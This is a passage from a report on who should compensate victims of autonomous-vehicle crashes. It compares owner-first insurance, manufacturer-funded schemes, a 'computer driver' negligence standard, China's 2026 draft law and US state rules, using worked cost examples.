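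Under owner-first laws, insurers may recover too little from manufacturers, leaving owners to pay for manufacturers' mistakes through their premiums. There is some evidence of this from ordinary cars, because keepers in Germany and operators in Japan already have to pay when a defect causes a crash. In Japan, the ministry reported in 2018 that insurers found it difficult in practice to recover these payments from manufacturers, and warned that recovery might become even harder with autonomous cars. This evidence is limited, because the ministry gave no count of claims and defects cause few ordinary crashes.

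The earlier count of disputes changes a lot if insurers rarely sue. With recourse after half of all crashes, the illustrative total was 1.8 disputes per crash. If insurers pursued the manufacturer after only 5% of crashes, the total would be

1 + 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.4 = 1.17.

That is below the 1.3 in the example where the manufacturer pays first. But manufacturers would face little financial pressure to correct their software, so the low number would not mean that the system worked well. Making recourse cheaper would restore some of that pressure but would probably also increase the number of claims.

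Rules on legal costs also affect the number of claims. In Britain and Germany, unlike in the United States, the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. If each side spends *c*, the loser pays everything, and the insurer has a probability *p* of winning, the insurer's expected legal cost is 2*c*(1 − *p*).

Under a loser-pays rule, an insurer with an 80% chance of winning expects to spend $28,000 on a suit that costs each side $70,000. If the manufacturer's share is 70%, suing makes sense once the insurer has paid more than $50,000, compared with $125,000 under the American rule. With a 30% chance of winning, the threshold is about $467,000, compared with about $333,000 under the American rule. European insurers therefore have more reason than American ones to sue over clear defects and less reason to sue over doubtful ones.

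### The fight over data

An insurer often needs the manufacturer's data to tell a clear defect from a doubtful one. A legal adviser quoted by Insurance Times warned there is "no guarantee" that carmakers will voluntarily give British insurers the information they need to explore recovering their payouts. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* could help, because it lets the government require companies to share information with private businesses, including insurers. In June 2026, the power to require this of authorized self-driving entities was not yet in force, but a similar power for passenger permits was, so a robotaxi company may have to share data before a company that sells cars to households does.

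In Japan, carmakers and insurers were still building a voluntary system for sharing Level 3 crash data in April 2025. The ministry wanted similar cooperation for Level 4 cars. The General Insurance Institute, 損害保険事業総合研究所 (2026), argues that relying on cooperation has limits and that a legal framework should specify which data an investigation requires.

In *EUデータ法と自動車データ利用に関する欧州保険業界の議論*, the institute's researcher 佐藤 (Sato) (2026) compares this with the EU Data Act. The Act began to apply in September 2025 and is meant to ensure fair access to data from connected products. European insurers have found that a general right to data leaves many points in dispute, including price and scope. They have discussed a separate law for cars and the use of neutral organizations to hold the data.

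One unresolved question is how to treat derived data, which a company produces by processing raw measurements. The camera image of the Austin pedestrian is raw data, but the software's classification of her as a shadow may count as derived. If the manufacturer could withhold that classification, the insurer would have a recording of the crash but not the best evidence of what went wrong.

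## Rules that make the manufacturer or fleet operator pay first

Disputes over crash data matter less to a victim if the company that holds the data also has to pay her. Several proposals would legally require that company to pay. This is already the case in many robotaxi crashes, because one company owns the car, operates it and wrote its software.

### When one company does everything

If a robotaxi from such a company hits the Austin pedestrian, she sues the same defendant under strict owner liability or manufacturer liability. No household has to argue with its insurer, and no insurer has to sue a separate software company. She doesn't depend on a household's $300,000 policy. The choice of rule still affects what she must prove, since only product liability requires her to show a defect.

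A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how this simplifies a claim. A human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Koopman, an engineer, notes that a report published by Cruise accepted that a human driver would not have dragged the woman. Widen, a law professor, thinks Cruise would in theory be liable for making her injuries worse, as a human driver would be. Cruise settled with her, reportedly for at least $8 million. The driver who hit her first was also responsible, but she didn't have to work out whether Cruise should pay as owner, operator or developer.

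Deciding who should pay becomes difficult again when different companies build, maintain and operate the cars. In Austin, people book Waymo's cars through Uber, which also manages cleaning and charging, and Jaguar built many of the cars. If a dirty sensor contributes to a crash, Waymo could blame the company running the depot, which could reply that the software should have kept the car off the road. The companies can settle such questions by contract, but an injured pedestrian needs one of them to pay her in full first. Japan's rule gives that duty to the transport company by treating it as the operator.

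Leasing could defeat a rule that makes owners pay. If an investment company owns the robotaxis and leases them to the operator, the Graves Amendment would probably override a state law that made the investor liable simply as the owner. If a household adds its Cybercab to Tesla's ride-hailing network, strict owner liability would make the household pay for a crash on a trip that Tesla arranged, with software that Tesla wrote, while a rule aimed at the fleet operator would make Tesla pay.

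### A fund that manufacturers pay for

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a more radical change in 2019. Under their scheme, called manufacturer enterprise responsibility, manufacturers of Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles would finance a national fund that pays for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. The scheme is modeled on workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault but limits their right to sue.

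The pedestrian would have to show that the car's operation injured her and document her medical costs and lost wages. She would not have to prove a defect or careless driving. She would send her claim to the owner's car insurer, which would pass it to the fund and earn a commission. An administrative judge would decide any dispute, usually from the documents alone.

The fund would pay:

- medical costs without an overall limit, apart from small charges such as $25 for a visit to a doctor;
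- up to $1 million in lost wages;
- up to $500,000 for pain and similar losses, according to a schedule of permanent or long-term injuries;
- up to $1 million to the heirs of someone who dies.

Suppose the pedestrian's $500,000 consists of $200,000 in medical costs, $100,000 in lost wages and $200,000 for pain. If she recovered fully, she would receive a little under $300,000, because the schedule covers only lasting injuries. If she were left with a permanent limp, she would also receive the amount the schedule allows for it. The owner could also claim for his broken wrist, since the fund covers people inside the car.

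In return, victims would lose the right to sue manufacturers for ordinary damages. They could still seek punitive damages where state law allows, and could sue outsiders such as a hacker who caused the crash. The fund would not pay for property damage, and manufacturers would no longer be liable for it, so the owner of a wrecked van would have to use his own insurance.

Each manufacturer would at first contribute according to its market share. Once the fund had enough data, it would base each manufacturer's contribution on the number and cost of its cars' crashes. A manufacturer whose cars cost the fund $300 each per year would then pay half as much per car as one whose cars cost $600. Victims could not bring claims against parts suppliers, but manufacturers could deal with faulty parts through their supply contracts.

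Abraham and Rabin consider this a much more direct incentive than owners' insurance. For premiums to make cars safer, buyers would have to compare quotes before choosing a car, and manufacturers would have to work out how many sales they had lost to high premiums. Hay and Spier avoid this problem by assuming in their model that buyers can already see how safe each car is.

The plan has a serious gap in the Austin case. The fund would not cover an injury caused by the owner's negligence, including a careless failure to install an update. The fund would have to prove the negligence, but if it did, the pedestrian would have to claim from the owner and his $300,000 policy. A British insurer would have to pay her first and could seek repayment from the owner later. Abraham and Rabin's plan would work better for victims if the fund did the same.

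It would also start late. Congress would have to enact it nationally, and it would take effect only when about 25% of registered vehicles were Level 4 or 5. Americans have roughly 290 million registered vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so reaching 25% would take more than four years even if every new vehicle were driverless from tomorrow and replaced an old one.

Ordinary product liability would apply until then. *Addressing Manufacturers' Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars* argues that courts should have a chance to hold manufacturers responsible under existing law before a fund replaces it. A 2019 proposal published by the Cato Institute goes further than the fund. It would replace driver negligence claims and product liability with automaker liability for every car, including those that people drive. This would avoid the 25% threshold and arguments about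 which kind of car was involved, but automakers would also have to pay for crashes caused by drunk and distracted drivers.

### Treating the software as a driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) suggest that legislatures keep negligence law but apply it to a new legal category, the "computer driver." If the computer drove negligently and caused harm, the victim could sue the manufacturer of the driving system for negligence.

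*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, by Koopman and Widen, defines the standard as what an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have done in similar circumstances. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. A manufacturer could not defend a bad left turn by pointing to its fleet's low crash rate, just as a human driver could not escape liability by citing twenty years without a crash.

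The Austin pedestrian would show that the car turned into a crosswalk while she was crossing it. Breaking a traffic law meant to protect people like her would be strong evidence of negligence and, in many states, enough to establish it. She wouldn't need to examine the software or propose a better design. Any carelessness of her own would reduce her award under the ordinary rules.

Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, expects this to resolve the vast majority of legal questions about automated vehicles and leave product liability to its more usual role. In the podcast, he estimates that trying to prove a design defect makes no sense in more than 90% of crashes. He gives no data for that figure, but the reasoning is sound for small claims, which are rarely worth the cost of an engineering expert. A small claim that the victim can prove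 with a video of the car running a red light is much like those insurers already settle by phone.

Judging software against a human driver doesn't cover every crash that a computer could prevent. Marchant and Bazzi thought a human driver would probably have hit Elaine Herzberg too, so her family might have lost a claim based on that standard. The family would have needed product liability to argue that the car should have used what its sensors detected. They could also have blamed the car's human operator, but a driverless car doesn't have one.

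Widen calls owner liability the worst possible outcome, because the owner has no control over the safety of the driving system. He and Koopman also point out that some states require as little as $25,000 of insurance, and that insurance laws don't always specify what a victim must prove to claim. Legislatures could answer the insurance objection by setting a high minimum and clear conditions for payment. The objection about control, which Sellwood also made, is harder to answer for households than for fleet operators.

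Widen and Wolf (2025) propose in *Human Masters/Robot Servants* that Congress bar states from imposing liability without fault on owners riding in highly automated vehicles, much as the Graves Amendment protects rental companies. On its own, this protection would leave some victims with only a product liability claim, so it needs a rule like the computer-driver proposal alongside it.

### Dividing liability by what the occupant could do

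Gurney's 2013 proposal also keeps some responsibility with people. It would make the manufacturer liable if the occupant was disabled, partly liable if the occupant was distracted, and not liable if the occupant was attentive. McLachlan and colleagues consider this kind of division more reasoned than making the owner strictly liable. Gurney would have claims brought against the company that made the driving technology, not the company that built the rest of the car.

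The right defendant for a pedestrian therefore depends on whether the occupant was watching the road, which she probably could not see. She would claim from him and his insurer if he was watching, but at least partly from the manufacturer if he was reading. The manufacturer would have a reason to argue that he was alert, while he would have a reason to deny it and might reduce his risk of liability by never looking at the road.

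The division makes most sense in a car that a person can take over in time, and little sense in a Cybercab. If the car is empty, there is no occupant whose attention a court could assess.

Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, deal with shared control by dividing driving into testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes and setting rules for when responsibility passes between the computer and the human. A person supervising the car could be negligent for failing to intervene when a reasonable person would have known to do so. The car would also need an effective way to monitor whether that person was paying attention. These rules protect someone who had only a second to react from taking all the blame for the computer's mistake, and they rely more on the car's records than on the occupant's memory.

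### China's 2026 draft

China's cabinet submitted a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the national legislature's Standing Committee on August 25, 2026. The current law assumes a human driver, according to USALI's *This Week in Asian Law*, and autonomous vehicles operate only under local pilot rules such as Shenzhen's.

Reports differ on what the draft would make manufacturers responsible for. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) says the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for an accident while the car is driving itself. Huang's *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (2026) says the draft settles who is responsible for violations or crashes at Level 3. But Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) and the unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to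 Automated Driving* describe a duty to handle traffic violations.

If a self-driving car fails to stop for a pedestrian, the manufacturer would have to deal with the violation unless it proved that the automated function had nothing to do with it. The violation could help the pedestrian show which side was responsible for the crash, but it would not by itself require the manufacturer to pay her hospital bill. The guide lists separate articles on crash investigation and compulsory insurance, and the general rules on accidents would still apply. The draft is therefore weaker evidence of a move to manufacturer liability than some headlines suggest.

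The draft would still help with proof, because police could retrieve the car's data after a crash and others would have a duty to cooperate. But an expert told Yicai Global that it doesn't address a system that switches itself off moments before impact. If the rule applied only when the system was on at the instant of the crash, a manufacturer could avoid responsibility through a handover that came too late for any human to manage.

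The draft would not affect most cars on Chinese roads, because cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules. It was still a proposal on September 7, when Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) described it. National bills in China normally go through three readings, so legislators may still clarify who pays for injuries.

### American laws on tickets and on payment

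Many American laws on driverless cars also specify who is responsible for a traffic violation without specifying who compensates a victim. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, but only for assessing whether the car obeyed traffic laws, so it doesn't make that owner pay the Austin pedestrian. It may also be unclear who owns the system when a household buys the car and subscribes to the software. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send an autonomous vehicle's manufacturer a notice of a violation, but the notice doesn't require the manufacturer to pay for anyone's injuries.

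Michigan went further with a 2016 law that requires a carmaker running an on-demand fleet through a state program to assume liability for each incident in which the driving system is at fault. The victim would know whom to sue, but the parties could still argue about whether "at fault" means that the system was defective or only that it drove worse than a careful person.

Some laws name the driving system as the driver. Widen criticized a Washington State bill that would have done this, because software is not a legal person and has no money. The bill would have required $5 million of insurance, but Widen thought it was unclear whether a victim would have to prove a design defect or only bad driving to collect on the policy. Koopman warned that in states with such laws, a victim might have to challenge the law before suing the company.

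A Virginia state work group has been studying liability for self-driving vehicles, along with safety, privacy and cybersecurity, according to *Virginia Moves Toward Regulating Self-Driving Vehicles Amid Safety and Liability Concerns* (Cline, 2026). Its staff recommended a permit process with several stages, and much of its July 24 meeting was about keeping local governments from making conflicting rules. A permit system can keep unsafe cars off the road and could require insurance, but the legislature would still have to decide who must compensate crash victims.

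*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) reports that Koopman largely blames manufacturers' lobbying for the differences among states, and that he favors an explicit federal duty of care with manufacturers responsible for breaches. His article with Widen is more protective of the states' role, arguing that a computer-driver category would let states keep regulating drivers while the federal government regulates equipment. Either approach could work, but a federal law would spare manufacturers from facing different standards in different states.

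### Manufacturers that volunteer to pay

A manufacturer can accept liability before a law requires it. Volvo promised in 2015 to accept liability for crashes in autonomous mode. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from crashes during automated parking, so that owners would not have to claim on their own insurance. Parking is a good place to start because the cars move slowly and most of the damage is to bumpers.

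General Motors made a smaller concession when the motorcyclist Nilsson sued it. According to Widen, the company admitted that its vehicle owed other road users a duty of care. If the case had gone to trial, the admission would have allowed the court to decide it based on how the car drove.

Voluntary promises protect victims less securely than a statute does. A pedestrian who has no contract with the carmaker may be unable to enforce a promise made in a press release or a sales agreement. The company can also change its terms for future cars, or limit the promise to crashes it agrees its software caused. But a clear written commitment to pay third parties would be evidence that a manufacturer trusts its system, and insurers could consider it when setting premiums.

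### Whether these rules reduce disputes

| Rule | What the pedestrian must prove | What can delay her payment | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer-financed fund | The car's operation injured her | Whether the owner's negligence caused the crash | A claim against the owner if the fund refuses to pay |
| Computer driver | The car drove worse than a careful human would have | Who was driving, her own fault | Claims by the manufacturer against suppliers or the owner |
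| Gurney's division | Which party was responsible, given the occupant's condition | What the occupant was doing | Claims between the occupant and the manufacturer |

The claimant must also prove her losses under each rule. Arguments about who was driving would be rare for a Cybercab and common for a car like Tensor's, which people can also drive. To avoid such arguments, Abraham and Rabin left Level 3 cars out of their plan. They expected people to drive Level 4 cars by hand only for small tasks, such as moving a few feet in a garage. If owners drive such cars for whole trips, the fund will have to decide who was in control.

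In the earlier illustration, each crash led to an average of 1.3 disputes when the manufacturer paid first, including 0.2 supplier claims. The fund would remove most of the supplier claims and bring the total down to about 1.1. But its disputes over owners' negligence would arise before the victim received any money. If the manufacturer had to pay first and recover from the owner later, the same disputes would not delay the victim's payment.

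The advantage over owner liability depends on how often insurers sue. The owner-first total was 1.8 with frequent recourse claims and 1.17 with rare ones. Manufacturer-first rules would therefore not always produce fewer disputes, but they more reliably charge the company that can fix the software, without requiring an insurer to win a lawsuit first.

### Price, innovation and crashes nobody could prevent

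Manufacturers object that they would have to pay for crashes they could not have prevented. This objection applies mainly to the fund, since the computer-driver rule makes them pay only when the driving system drives carelessly. Suppose crashes cost $600 per car per year and the driving system is responsible for 60% of that. Making the manufacturer pay for everything would add $240 a year, or $20 a month, to what it already owes for its own errors. If it passed on the whole amount, a Cybercab subscription would rise from $299 to $319 a month, but the owner's liability insurance should become cheaper.

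Abraham and Rabin argue that charging manufacturers for unavoidable crashes encourages research that could make such crashes avoidable. In one of their examples, two cars normally warn each other by radio, but one car's radio fails and they collide. The manufacturer of the car with the working radio would still pay for injuries to that car's occupants, so it would have a reason to design cars that cope when other cars send no warning.

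The argument is weaker when another person was plainly careless. Abraham and Rabin would not make the fund pay a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car, since the car's operation did not cause the injury in any meaningful sense. They also acknowledge a strong objection to paying a drunk driver who crashes into an autonomous car, and suggest excluding the worst cases. Widen gives the extreme example of a distraught person jumping in front of a car that nobody could have stopped as a reason not to impose strict liability on anyone. Such exclusions are fair to manufacturers, but each one gives the parties something more to dispute.

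Manufacturers also worry about the effect on innovation. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* notes that unclear or overly threatening liability rules could restrict sales of automated vehicles, and cites an argument for limiting manufacturers' liability if they take reasonable measures to control risks. But Abraham and Rabin argue that profits from driverless cars will be large enough to keep companies investing, and that payments into a fund would be steadier than jury awards. Walker Smith concluded that even ordinary product liability, though imperfect, is probably compatible with the adoption of automated driving.

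The promise of steadier costs is only partly convincing because the plan keeps punitive damages, which made up most of what the jury ordered Tesla to pay in *Benavides*. A manufacturer could pay into the fund every year and still face an enormous verdict. Capping punitive damages would make its costs more predictable, but would also weaken the main penalty for a company that knowingly sold dangerous software.
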